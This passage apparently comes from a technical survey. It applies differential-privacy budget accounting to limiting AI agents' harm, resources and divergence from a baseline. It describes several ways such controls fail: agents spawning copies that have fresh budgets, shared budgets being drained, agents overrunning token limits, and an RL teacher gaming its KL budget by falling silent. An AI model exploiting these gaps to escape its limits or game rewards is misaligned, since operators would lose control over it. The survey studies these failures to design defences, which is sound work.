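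A composition theorem's total for single-answer mechanisms also holds for conversations with the same epsilons and deltas, however they are interleaved. Vadhan and Wang proved this for pure differential privacy in 2021. Lyu, and then Vadhan and Zhang, extended it to (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Similar results hold for trade-off curves and for Rényi accounting at a fixed order.

Regehr and colleagues explain that the proof for trade-off curves and Rényi accounting treats interleaving as a kind of post-processing. For any fixed pair of neighbouring datasets, each conversation can be replaced by a single output with the same privacy guarantee. That output is enough to produce every answer in the conversation, whatever the analyst asks, without going back to the data. Interleaved conversations therefore reveal no more than the single outputs that replace them.

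*Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (2023) covers analysts who also start new interactive sessions as they go and choose how much privacy loss to allow in each. Haney, Shoemate and colleagues prove that every valid privacy filter or odometer for single-answer mechanisms also works in this setting, under all three kinds of accounting.

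Copies of an AI agent that work in parallel can likewise share one harm ledger, since the union bound doesn't depend on the order of the actions. But the gate has to check the balance and deduct the allowance in one indivisible step. Otherwise two copies could both see the last 0.1% of the budget and both use it. Each allowance must also stay valid no matter what the other copies are doing, because an action that is harmless alone can be dangerous if another copy has just switched off the backups.

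### Separate budgets for separate accounts

Snowflake tallies privacy loss separately for each customer account. If ten accounts each have a limit of B and their owners pool the answers, the bound on the total loss is 10B. Designers have long known about this kind of collusion, and some accept the risk when the account holders are competitors who are unlikely to cooperate.

Separate budgets can fail even if nobody colludes. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Caulfield and colleagues, 2025) shows this for the Attribution API, a draft web standard that adopted Cookie Monster's accounting. Suppose 20 advertisers each run a measurement that includes Mr. X's data, and the results affect which ads a news site displays the following week. The new ads carry information about all 20 results. Another advertiser that measures responses to those ads can learn about Mr. X indirectly, although its budget covers only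 its own query. With n other advertisers, Mr. X's privacy loss to this advertiser can be ε + nε′ instead of ε, where ε′ is positive.

Adding a shared limit on top of the separate budgets creates a second leak. Suppose many advertisers run a first measurement and ask a follow-up question only if the result is high. The shared budget is then more likely to run out when the true value is high, so a newcomer whose first query is refused can infer that the value was probably high. A lone analyst would learn nothing from a refusal, having already seen the answers that led to it, but the newcomer hasn't seen them. The proof needs at least 18 other advertisers when each budget is 1.

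The remedy is to base the privacy guarantee on the shared budget, which limits what all the advertisers can learn together, even if they exchange information. The separate budgets can stay as a way to divide the shared budget.

For AI agents, separate budgets are even less reliable, because copies of the same model may cooperate without any agreement. An agent that can start new copies, each with a fresh budget, has no effective limit, so all the copies need to draw on one budget.

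### Draining a shared budget

Anyone who can spend from a shared budget can use it up. On the web, any site can call the Attribution API, and extra domain names are cheap to register. If each device has a shared budget of 8 and each domain can spend up to 1, a hostile site can quickly redirect a visitor through eight of its own domains, each of which records an ad and requests a report. That one visit uses up the device's shared budget for the current period, and honest advertisers then get empty reports.

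Big Bird, Tholoniat and colleagues' proposed defence, ties use of the budget to what people do. Normal measurement needs a person to see an ad on one site and later buy something on another. Big Bird therefore limits how much of the shared budget can be used for ads from any one site, and how much any one shop can use. It also allows at most two or three domains to start using the budget after a single user action, such as a click. For each period of data, the browser deducts from all the relevant budgets. If any of them is too low, it deducts from none and drops that period's data.

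The size of the shared budget follows from normal use. Let N be the number of shops that measure ads on one device in a period, M the number of sites that display those ads, and n the number of shops that measure ads from the same site. Ignoring advertising intermediaries, the shared budget is

ε_shared = max(N, n × M) × ε_advertiser.

In data from the advertising company Criteo, N = 4, M = 2 and n = 4 are conservative estimates that cover 85% of devices. If each advertiser has a budget of 1, the shared budget is 8.

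Tholoniat and colleagues tested the defence on data from 1.4 million devices. They gave the attacker the traffic of the ten busiest sites and 25 extra domains. The table shows the median error in honest advertisers' measurements:

| System | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets only | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Shared budget, no defence | 5.2% | 48.5% |
| Shared budget with Big Bird | 5.2% | 5.5% |

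Separate budgets can't be drained in this way, but they lack a sound overall guarantee. Big Bird's result also depends on the limit set for each ad site. With a limit of 0.5 instead of 2, honest advertisers hit it themselves, and the error rises to 14% without any attack. A limit of 5 doesn't stop the attacker, and the error is about 20%.

A much stronger attacker, who knows how much of every limit remains on every device, raised the error to 28.6%. Using more than about ten domains didn't help this attacker, but using busier sites did. The error was 10.9% when the attacker used the sites ranked 41st to 50th in traffic instead of the top ten. The design aims to make attacks depend on traffic, because real visitors are much harder to get than domain names. The draft standard has since adopted Big Bird and added a section on the limits of separate budgets.

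Someone could attack a harm ledger in the same way. Suppose a customer-service agent has a daily risk budget and every refund uses some of it. A hostile customer could use up the budget with hundreds of plausible complaints and stop the agent from helping anyone else. Limits on each customer would reduce the damage, as long as one person can't easily pose as many customers.

### When the budget runs out

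Some systems openly reject queries that would exceed the limit. On Snowflake, such a query fails until the budget refreshes. This behavior is easy to understand, but it can end useful work early, as with the central ledger that stopped after three of 80 queries. When each month of data had its own budget, rather than each week, that ledger allowed only one query.

Systems with individual accounts can't openly refuse a query, because each person's remaining budget depends on private data. If Ann's browser reported that it had no budget left for a shoe advertiser, it would reveal that she had seen the shoe ads. So the browser keeps sending encrypted reports but leaves out the data for any period whose budget is exhausted. This biases the advertiser's totals, and the advertiser can't tell from the reports. Cookie Monster partly remedies this with a second noisy query, which counts how many reports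 might be affected but also uses some of the budget.

People also find ways around a strict budget. Analysts usually need many trial runs before they settle on a method, and Desfontaines argues in the thesis that counting all of them against the budget is incompatible with practical work. As a compromise, Desfontaines suggests counting automatic tuning on the data but not manual experiments, and also recommends reserving some budget in case a mistake forces the organisation to publish a corrected version. Trial runs of an AI agent can go uncounted only if they happen in a sandbox with no access to real systems.

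Running out of budget is more dangerous for an agent than for a database. A curator can stop answering questions at any time without making anyone's privacy worse. But if a gate stops an agent halfway through moving a company's records, the old copy may be gone and the new one incomplete. Silently skipping the action would be worse, because the agent would continue as if the action had worked. The operator therefore needs to reserve part of the budget for finishing or undoing a task safely, and the gate has to refuse new work once only that reserve is left.

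## Budgets for what can be inferred from many answers

The accounting used for privacy loss might also cap other harms that come from what people can infer from a series of answers, if whoever gives the answers can make them less precise or withhold them. Computer scientists have used privacy budgets to prevent one such harm, false discoveries in statistics. Others have since tried to set budgets for the dangerous knowledge that people can gain from a language model and the personal data that an AI agent discloses over a whole session.

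### How reusing a test set produces false discoveries

People who build a predictive model usually set part of their data aside as a test set, or holdout set. They fit the model to the rest, the training set, and then measure its accuracy on the test set. The measurement is fair as long as the model doesn't depend on the test data. In practice, people look at the score, adjust the model and test again, which makes the adjusted model depend on the test data.

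*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) discusses Kaggle's prediction competitions. Entrants see their scores on the same test set throughout a competition, and Kaggle then scores the final entries on previously unused data. The two sets of scores often differ because entrants have fitted their models to quirks of the reused test set.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates the problem with 20,000 records, split equally into a training set and a test set. Each record has 10,000 random attributes and a yes-or-no label chosen by coin toss, so no model can predict the labels more than 50% of the time. The simulated analyst keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation in each. About 500 attributes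 pass by luck. The analyst then predicts the label by a vote of 500 attributes, which is right more than 63% of the time on the test set.

The chosen attributes have an average correlation of only about 0.015 with the label in the test set, and only because the analyst discarded attributes that lacked it. One such attribute is useless for prediction, but 500 weak correlations in the same direction add up to a score of 63%. On fresh data, the score falls back to 50%.

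### Why private answers generalise

Differential privacy prevents this. Suppose the analyst sees only an ε-differentially private mechanism's answers about the test data. Processing those answers can't increase the privacy loss, so the analyst's next question is also the output of an ε-differentially private process, however the analyst chose it.

Now suppose that question asks what share of people have some property. If a stranger from the same population had taken Mr. X's place in the data, the probability of the analyst asking the same question would have changed by at most a factor of e^ε. Mr. X would then have had no influence on the question, so he would be as likely to have the property as anyone else in the population. Therefore, even when he is in the data, his chance of having it is within a factor of e^ε of the population's. The same is true of everyone in the sample, so on average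 the share in the sample is within about ε of the share in the population.

Some experts already knew this argument about averages, but Dwork and colleagues proved that large errors are also rare. In their 2015 version, if an ε-differentially private process picks the question and there are n records, the chance that the sample overstates the true share by ε or more is at most 3e^(−ε²n). With 10,000 records and ε = 0.03, this bound is about one in 2,700. A privacy budget on the test set therefore also limits the risk of false discoveries, and composition theorems can be used to calculate how many questions it covers.

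### Thresholdout

The 2015 paper turns this into an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training set freely but can access the test set only through the algorithm. The curator sets a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget B. For each question, Thresholdout compares the training-set average with the test-set average.

Thresholdout adds noise before comparing the gap with the threshold. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training-set average. The analyst could have computed that number anyway and learns only that the two sets agree. If the gap is larger, the analyst has probably overfitted. Thresholdout then returns the test-set average with Laplace noise, deducts one from B and draws new noise for the threshold. When B reaches zero, Thresholdout stops answering.

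The total epsilon is at most 2B/(σn), where B is the budget, n is the size of the test set and σ is the scale of the noise. This bound doesn't depend on the number of questions, because only overfitted questions use up the budget. Thresholdout can give most answers without using any of the budget because the noise in the threshold hides any one person's effect on those answers too.

In the simulation, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the test set, and the accuracy it reported was off by at most about four percentage points, the size of the threshold. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

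However, the simulation used less noise than the proof requires. Under the formula in the paper's main theorem, a curator needs about 17 million test records to answer 1,000 questions to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence and room for ten overfitted questions. The simulation had 10,000, so it shows that the method can work well in practice, but not that a curator could realistically get enough records for the guarantee to apply.

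### How many questions a dataset can support

The limit depends on how the curator answers and on whether the analyst chooses questions adaptively:

| Method | Questions that n records can support |
|---|---|
| Exact averages, all questions fixed in advance | Exponentially many in n |
| Exact averages, adaptive choice | At most about n |
| Separate noise on each answer, adaptive choice | About n² |
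| Coordinated noise, adaptive choice, unlimited computing time | Exponentially many in n |

The n² comes from advanced composition. One person can change an average by at most 1/n, so noise of size τ gives each answer an epsilon of about 1/(nτ). The total epsilon has to stay near τ for the answers to be right to within τ. Basic composition gives a total of m/(nτ) for m questions, so m can grow only in proportion to n. Advanced composition reduces the total to about √m/(nτ), ignoring logarithms, which lets m grow in proportion to n².

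Coordinated noise allows far more questions, but the computing time grows with the number of possible records. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 10^30 possible records.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient method can give valid answers to much more than n³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n², which matches what adding separate noise to each answer achieves. Both results assume, as most of modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. In the proof, an analyst who knows the true population uses the answers to work out which records are in the sample, then asks a question on which that sample is unrepresentative. The limit also applies to Thresholdout,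 which can answer many more questions in total but only if B stays below about n².

Steinke and Ullman conclude that an efficient curator who must face any possible analyst may as well use differential privacy. Few real analysts are as hostile as the worst case, so the limit for ordinary work may be much higher.

### Measuring dangerous knowledge

A company that offers a language model to the public can filter each answer for dangerous content, but harmless answers can add up to a harmful one. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring how much closer the answers bring someone to a forbidden conclusion. Let p be the probability that the person gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question beforehand, and p′ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

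p′ × ln(p′/p).

The logarithm resembles a privacy loss, but on its own it would be the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for one from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by p′ makes the leakage about 0.02 in the first case and 2 in the second. If several answers to the question would be dangerous, their leakages are added together, and becoming surer of a harmless answer doesn't count.

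An information censorship mechanism changes or withholds the model's answers so that the expected leakage stays below a limit ε. The limit must hold for every set of k questions and for every starting belief in a class that the company specifies. Differential privacy does not need such a class, because its inequality holds whatever the observer already believes.

The limit also applies only to average leakage, so it allows rare but severe leaks. Suppose a secret has a million equally likely values, and a mechanism reveals it 5% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing. The expected leakage is only about 0.7 nats, or one bit, yet the person has a 5% chance of learning the secret. Dwork and colleagues raised this objection to average measures of information in 2015. They instead used max-information, which limits how much any output can raise the probability of any dataset. A limit of one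 bit on that measure would keep the chance of guessing the secret to two in a million.

### When answers depend on each other

Suppose a mechanism keeps the expected leakage of each single answer below ε. Glukhov and colleagues bound the leakage of k answers by

kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + D_k,

where Dⱼ measures how much answer j depends on the earlier answers once the truth about the forbidden question is known. To see why the extra terms matter, imagine that the secret is a single bit. One answer is a coin toss, and another is the same coin toss, reversed if the secret is 1. Each answer alone is pure chance, but together they reveal the secret, and the whole leakage is in D₂. If the answers are independent given the truth, the extra terms vanish and the bound is kε, as in basic composition.

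For mutual information, which counts everything the person learns, this bound is standard. The paper's theorem counts only dangerous conclusions, but its proof has a gap because the last step sums over all conclusions. Suppose a dangerous conclusion is true with probability one half. If it is true, two answers are independent coin tosses, and if it is false, they always match. Each answer alone leaks nothing, and the answers are independent whenever the dangerous conclusion is true, so a bound that counts only dangerous conclusions is zero. But if the two answers differ, the conclusion must be true. A company can avoid this problem by budgeting mutual information, which is never smaller than the expected leakage.

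The bound also requires the person to fix all k questions in advance. Glukhov and colleagues assume that people can ask each question in a fresh conversation, so the mechanism can't take earlier answers into account and has to assess each question against the beliefs a person might start with. Someone who chooses questions along the way has already learned from earlier answers, and may learn a lot from an answer that would tell a beginner little. In differential privacy, each mechanism's epsilon holds whatever the analyst has seen so far, so the composition bound still holds when the analyst chooses questions based on earlier answers.

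### The cost of withholding answers

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a mechanism that meets their definition. It adapts randomised response, a survey method, by withholding answers instead of giving false ones. The mechanism passes on the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns something harmless, such as an empty reply. An empty reply leaks nothing, so the expected leakage falls to t times what it would have been. The company therefore sets t to ε divided by the largest expected leakage from any single answer, or to 1 if that ratio exceeds 1.

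Suppose the largest leakage is 2 and the company wants to limit the total over 100 questions to 2. Each question then gets an ε of 0.02, and t is 1%. An honest user gets an empty reply 99 times out of 100, and the model's usefulness falls to 1% of what it was. The protection is also weak, because a person who asks the same forbidden question 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the full answer at least once. The budget allows this because it limits only the average leakage.

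The company could apply the mechanism only to sensitive topics, but it would need to recognise every topic that could contribute to a forbidden conclusion. It would also need to know the largest possible leakage over all questions and beliefs, which nobody can calculate for a language model. If the estimate is half the true figure, the real leakage can be twice the budget. Glukhov and colleagues prove results about this defence but don't test it on a model.

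A better mechanism might let honest users learn more, but only up to a limit. Glukhov and colleagues prove that what an honest user can learn from an answer is at most ε, plus whatever the user's question involves beyond the forbidden one, plus whatever the answer reveals about harmless conclusions. Someone asking about an unrelated subject might lose little, but a toxicologist whose legitimate question overlaps almost entirely with a forbidden one can learn barely more than an attacker.

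### Privacy accounting for an agent's whole session

AI agents that handle personal data leak it in more ways than a chatbot does, because they send queries to databases, pass values to outside services and write notes that other sessions may read. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) survey the research in *Agents That Know Too Much*. They describe accounting for a privacy budget over a whole session as an open problem and call composition the "single most important technical gap".

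For steps that are all differentially private, privacy filters already close much of this gap because they let an analyst choose each query and its epsilon along the way. Most steps have no epsilon, though, and these are harder to handle. An agent might run a differentially private query, open a document that it has permission to read, and save a redacted summary. Lahjouji and Colaco found no framework that combines these protections into one guarantee. Of the methods they reviewed, only information-flow control addresses both leaks that build up over several steps and inferences across sessions. It labels sensitive data and blocks it from going where its label forbids, but it doesn't add up risk.

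*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) solves a narrower problem. Suppose an agent holds a patient's age and blood test results and sends them to a diagnostic service that might be dishonest. Existing tools add fresh noise every time the agent releases a number, so the service can ask for the same number repeatedly and average out the noise. It can also ask for numbers calculated from the private ones, and some formulas magnify small differences. For x between 1 and 100, releasing 1/x can make nearby values of x up to 100 times easier to tell apart than the nominal epsilon implies.

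RootGuard adds noise to each private value once, at the start, and stores the result. It uses these stored values to answer every later request, including requests for calculated numbers. By the post-processing rule, these later answers cause no further privacy loss, no matter how many the service requests or how it chooses them. If the agent knows which formula the service will use, RootGuard can also give more of the privacy budget to the values that affect the result most.

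Anshumaan and colleagues tested RootGuard on eight medical formulas with data from a US health survey. In one test, a service tried to reconstruct a private value from either one or 16 requests, plus the final request needed for the diagnosis. When each request got fresh noise, the service's error fell from 16.5% with one request to 5.9% with 16. With RootGuard, the error stayed at 22.4% when all values had equal budgets, and at 15.1% when the most important values had larger budgets.

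RootGuard also made the medical results more accurate. At ε = 0.1 per release, and with about two requests per private value before the final one, the average error was 7.8% with RootGuard and 20.3% with fresh noise. In 21,600 sessions with a real language model, GPT-5.4 nano, the errors were 7.6% and 22.2%.

Much of that accuracy comes from how the comparison treats the budget. RootGuard uses the other method's total for the whole session on the initial noise, so each private value gets more than twice the epsilon of a single release. With a smaller total, allowing about one request per value, the errors were 13.6% and 20.5%. The reconstruction test used a lower epsilon per value than the headline accuracy result, so the two sets of figures come from different settings.

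The guarantee is also weaker than ordinary differential privacy, because the permitted privacy loss grows with the distance between two values. At ε = 0.1 the noise moves a number by about 2% of its range on average, which hides small differences but not whether a result is high or low. RootGuard depends on the agent recognising every private value, and Anshumaan and colleagues tested it only on numbers, for one user at a time. A new blood test would need new noise and more budget.

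### Where the bound comes from

These methods can limit what people infer because the gate can change or withhold an answer. In Thresholdout and RootGuard, the gate adds the noise, so its operator knows the bound on each loss, as a privacy curator does. A company that censors dangerous knowledge also controls how often its model answers, but it has to estimate how much each answer could reveal.

Most actions of an AI agent are harder to add noise to. Adding noise to a bank transfer, for example, would send the wrong amount. A gate could instead approve each action at random with probability t. This would multiply both the chance of harm from each proposed action and the amount of useful work by t, and the operator would still need to know how dangerous the approved actions are.

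## Budgets for resources and for influence

An operator who can't add noise to an agent's actions can still limit the resources the agent uses and its influence, meaning how far its behaviour departs from a trusted baseline. Resources are easier to limit because software can count dollars, tool calls and computing time exactly. Limiting influence requires probability theory, and the inequality that defines differential privacy applies to it almost unchanged.

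### Counting what agents use

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a team of four research agents, two of which got stuck asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days before anyone noticed and cost $47,000. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets.

Ye and Tan propose a contract that limits every resource an agent uses. The agent can delegate work to helpers, but their budgets come out of its own. The amount it uses plus the amount it hands out can't exceed the amount it received. If this conservation rule holds for every agent, it follows without any probability theory that all of them together can't use more than the operator gave the first one, however many helpers there are.

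In a test on 50 research topics, three agents shared 100,000 tokens, and the budgets handed out never exceeded the total. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens nevertheless used 56,000. The monitor checks the count between calls to the language model, and the number of tokens a call uses isn't known until it ends, so the monitor can block the next call but can't stop the current one. A stricter counter would reserve the most tokens a call could use before it starts and return the unused ones afterwards. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much of the budget each action will use and deducts the actual amount afterwards. This leaves more of the budget available, but a low estimate can lead to an overrun.

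Limits may also reduce performance. On 70 programming problems, Ye and Tan's agents used 90% fewer tokens with a contract than without one, and solved 53% of the problems instead of 60%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a test with 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size.

A program can also copy a budget stored as an ordinary number and spend it twice. Khan's software library prevents this by representing a budget as an object that a program can transfer but not copy. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) applies the same rule to allowances for harm.

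Even a budget that nobody can copy can be overspent when messages get lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a coordinator that may make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B pays. A sends its payment request, but the reply never arrives. The coordinator assumes that A has crashed and gives its unit to B, which pays again. Then A's original payment goes through, making three payments on a budget of two. Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because the coordinator can't tell a lost reply from a payment that never happened. Zhu and Wang's system keeps the unit reserved until it has proof of what happened and writes the unit off if no proof arrives, so some of the budget may be wasted but the agents can't overspend it.

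Agents are poor at estimating their own budgets. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested five models that were current in spring 2026 on puzzles, searches, software repair and warehouse management. At each step, the model had to estimate how much more budget it would need or declare the task impossible. On every task, every model underestimated more often than it overestimated. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The budget counter therefore belongs outside the agent. The agent's estimates can still save money. Stopping a run as soon as the model called it impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

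### Counting actions

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes that regulators limit the number of actions an agent may take without a human. Existing rules, such as the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, are based on the computing power used to train a model. Osogami argues that this misses agents whose abilities come mostly from computing done while they work. Under the simplest version of the proposal, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions have a very low risk. If several agents pass work to each other, the limit applies to their connected actions combined. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a limit, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

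This budget counts every action equally, like the early limits on the number of questions to a database. Developers would also decide what counts as an action, and a single action that runs a script can do the work of thousands. Evidence of safety is hard to get, because ruling out a rare disaster takes a very large number of runs without one. If an agent has 100 possible actions, every sequence that passed the test also has 100 untested continuations. Osogami presents the proposal as a starting point for research. A limit on length at least forces an agent to stop for human review.

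### Resources that agents can earn, exchange or borrow

Counters work best for resources that only go down. In BAGEN's warehouse task, the agent also earns revenue and can draw on credit. An agent that starts with $1,000 and resells whatever it buys can spend the same money 100 times, so a cap on its losses still allows $100,000 of purchases. A cap on total spending prevents this, as long as revenue doesn't raise the cap.

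Exchange between resources causes a different problem. Suppose an agent has $500 and 100 calls to a paid service, and extra calls cost $1 each. It can make 600 calls by spending the $500 on extra calls, even though each counter is correct. Zhu and Wang's system forbids such exchanges unless someone has separately authorised a conversion rule. Lin and colleagues treat each resource limit as independent and leave exchange to future work.

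An agent can also use other people's resources, for example by persuading a colleague to place an order or logging in with a password it found in a file. Zhu and Wang's guarantee doesn't cover effects that bypass the gateway. Permissions are also hard to budget because using one doesn't exhaust it, and some, such as the right to create accounts, can produce more. An operator can count how often an agent uses a permission, but the count doesn't measure what each use achieves. Spending doesn't measure this either, since the same $50 of server time can run a backup or a phishing campaign.

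### The privacy inequality for behaviour

Influence budgets compare an AI with a baseline, which could be a person or an older model. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the AI is at most e^ε times as likely as the baseline to take any given action. The proof of basic composition then applies, with the AI and the baseline in place of the two neighbouring datasets. An episode consists of n actions and the world's response to each. The world responds to the same history in the same way whoever is acting, so the responses cancel when we divide the AI's probability of the episode by the baseline's:

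P_AI(episode) / P_base(episode) = [P_AI(a₁) / P_base(a₁)] × … × [P_AI(aₙ) / P_base(aₙ)],

where each action's probability is conditional on the history before it. Every factor is at most e^ε, so the product is at most e^(nε). Adding up the probabilities of all the episodes that end in harm gives

P_AI(harm) ≤ e^(nε) × P_base(harm).

The bound holds for every outcome, so nobody has to list the possible harms or predict how the world will respond. But it assumes people treat the AI and the baseline alike. If customers trust the AI more and follow its bad advice more often, the responses don't cancel.

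The bound also limits good outcomes. If the total factor is ten and the baseline cures a patient one time in 1,000, the AI can't do so more than one time in 100.

A gate that can compute both probabilities can use their actual ratio for each proposed action instead of fixing ε for each step. It adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total and refuses any action that would take the total above a budget B. Every sequence of actions the gate allows then has a ratio of at most e^B, so the AI is at most e^B times as likely as the baseline to cause harm, provided that stopping is harmless.

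An entry is negative when the AI is less likely than the baseline to take the action it proposes. Negative entries can count as credits because the ratios multiply. Charging for actual losses failed for "name and shame" because the loss appeared in the ledger only after the records had been released, but here the gate receives the ratio before the action takes effect.

### The square-root saving returns

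So far the inequality has applied in one direction only, so the AI could avoid some of the baseline's actions completely. If the AI must also be at least e^(−ε) times as likely as the baseline to take each action, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities stays between −ε and ε, like a privacy loss. The proof of advanced composition then applies.

Suppose the baseline causes serious harm in one episode in a million, and the AI takes 1,000 steps with ε = 0.01. Basic composition allows that probability to grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which bounds the chance of harm at 2.2%. Advanced composition, with a slack of one in a million, allows a factor of about 5.5, so the bound including the slack is 6.5 in a million. The square-root saving works here because departures from a baseline can cancel, whereas it mostly failed for sums of harm because harms can't.

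An AI under this limit can't do much better than the baseline, though. The average logarithm of the ratio over the whole episode is at most 1,000 × 0.01²/2, or 0.05. By Pinsker's inequality, the AI can't change the probability of any outcome, including the baseline's mistakes, by more than about 16 percentage points.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to get more improvement from a limited ratio. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, motivates the proposal with the example of an agent that is told only to make money on the stock market and so wouldn't care if it caused a crash. Taylor's quantilizer ranks the baseline's actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that make up a fraction q of the baseline's behaviour, and picks among them at random in the baseline's proportions. With q = 0.1, the actions it keeps are ten times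 as likely as under the baseline, and it never takes the others.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's main results. If the costs missing from the score average at most k under the baseline, they average at most k/q under the quantilizer. For example, if the baseline's hidden costs average $2 per job, those of a quantilizer with q = 0.1 average at most $20. In the worst case, all the hidden cost falls on the action whose probability the strategy has raised by the largest factor, which means this factor determines the limit. A quantilizer raises nearly all its chosen actions by the same factor, so no other strategy with the same limit gets a higher score.

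The guarantee requires a limit on hidden benefits. Suppose the baseline takes two actions equally often, one with a hidden benefit of $1,000 and the other with a hidden cost of $1,000. The average hidden cost is zero, but a quantilizer might keep only the harmful action.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games with misleading scores. One game rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward instead of for moving and staying upright. In all three, ordinary reinforcement learning scored high but missed the real goal. The quantilizers did better, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was video pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers were trained approximations, and their errors may have affected the results more than the theory did.

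### One step at a time or the whole plan

Carey treats an agent's whole policy for an episode as a single action, which keeps the bound on risk from growing with each step. Suppose the baseline causes serious harm in one episode in a million. A quantilizer that chooses again at every step with q = 0.1 can multiply the risk by ten each time, so after six steps the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the risk. If the AI instead has one tenfold budget for the whole episode, the bound is one in 100,000.

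Individually harmless steps can combine badly. For example, an employee might have an independent 10% chance each day of doing each of six slightly unusual things, such as exporting a customer list or turning off a notification. Each is harmless alone, but doing all six exposes the company's data. The employee does all six on one day in a million, whereas a step-by-step quantilizer that happens to score all six actions highly will do them all every time.

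If hidden costs depend only on individual actions and not on combinations, step-by-step quantilization is much safer. Each step's expected cost rises at most tenfold, so the total does too. The post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes the related assumption that costs are independent, and extends quantilization to repeated decisions with an efficient algorithm. But an operator who worries about combinations can't make this assumption.

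Splitting a tenfold budget equally over ten steps leaves each step a factor of about 1.26, and splitting it over 1,000 steps leaves each about 1.0023. Choosing among complete plans avoids dividing the budget. For example, the baseline could generate ten plans, and the AI could carry out the one with the highest score. The AI can choose a harmful plan only if at least one of the ten is harmful, so the risk is at most ten times the baseline's. The AI has to follow the chosen plan to the end, because choosing again halfway through would multiply the risk a second time.

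### Limiting the average departure

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often limit the average logarithm of the ratio instead of its maximum. This average, taken over the AI's own behaviour, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the Rényi divergence of order 1. Limiting the average gives much weaker protection against rare disasters. If the maximum log ratio for an episode is 1, a harm with a baseline probability of one in a million can rise to at most 2.7 in a million. If the average is 1, it can rise to about 9.5%, because the AI can depart far from the baseline in those episodes as long as it stays close to it in the rest.

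Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, the KL divergence times some weight λ. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the ideal result of this training, in which each output's baseline probability is multiplied by e^(reward/λ) and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. If the reward for a whole episode lies between 0 and 1, this also limits the maximum ratio to e^(1/λ), which is about 22,000 when λ = 0.1. But if the agent can earn up to 1 at each of 100 steps, the limit rises to e^1000, which is too high to offer any protection.

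### When the baseline is an imitation

The ratio bound is useful only if the baseline is unlikely to cause harm. For a language model, the baseline is usually a model that has learned to imitate people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a serious weakness. Even if a person would never do some terrible thing, a model of that person gives it a small probability because the training data can't rule it out. An AI can therefore do that thing while staying within a modest distance of the model.

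The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the person's behaviour. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its initial weight. For any program that predicts the person well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to maximising reward. Both programs fit all past data equally well, so if the switch takes 30 extra bits to describe, the second program keeps about one billionth of the first one's weight.

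An AI can therefore wait for the new event and then follow the reward-maximising program, which uses about 30 bits of KL divergence, or 21 nats (units based on natural logarithms). The AI uses this amount only once and can then follow the program for the rest of its lifetime. More training data helps only by making the simplest new event more complex to describe, and that complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

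Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, played a student and served as the baseline for an AI playing a teacher. The AI earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone, and had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for an episode of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because after several silences the baseline was also likely to stay silent.

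Another language model, GPT-3.5, rated the original model's teaching above that of the AI with 20 nats in 89% of comparisons, and above that of the AI with 10 nats in 85%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the AI was silent at least as often, although its divergence per token was lower. A budget therefore has to limit the total divergence, because behaviour can change a lot even when the average divergence per token is small.

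A silent teacher is far from a catastrophe, and the experiment confirms only part of the theory. Silence is a simple pattern, but the experiment doesn't show that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple. Still, a budget of 10 nats allows something the baseline does once in 22,000 episodes to occur in every episode. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even one in 22,000 training conversations.

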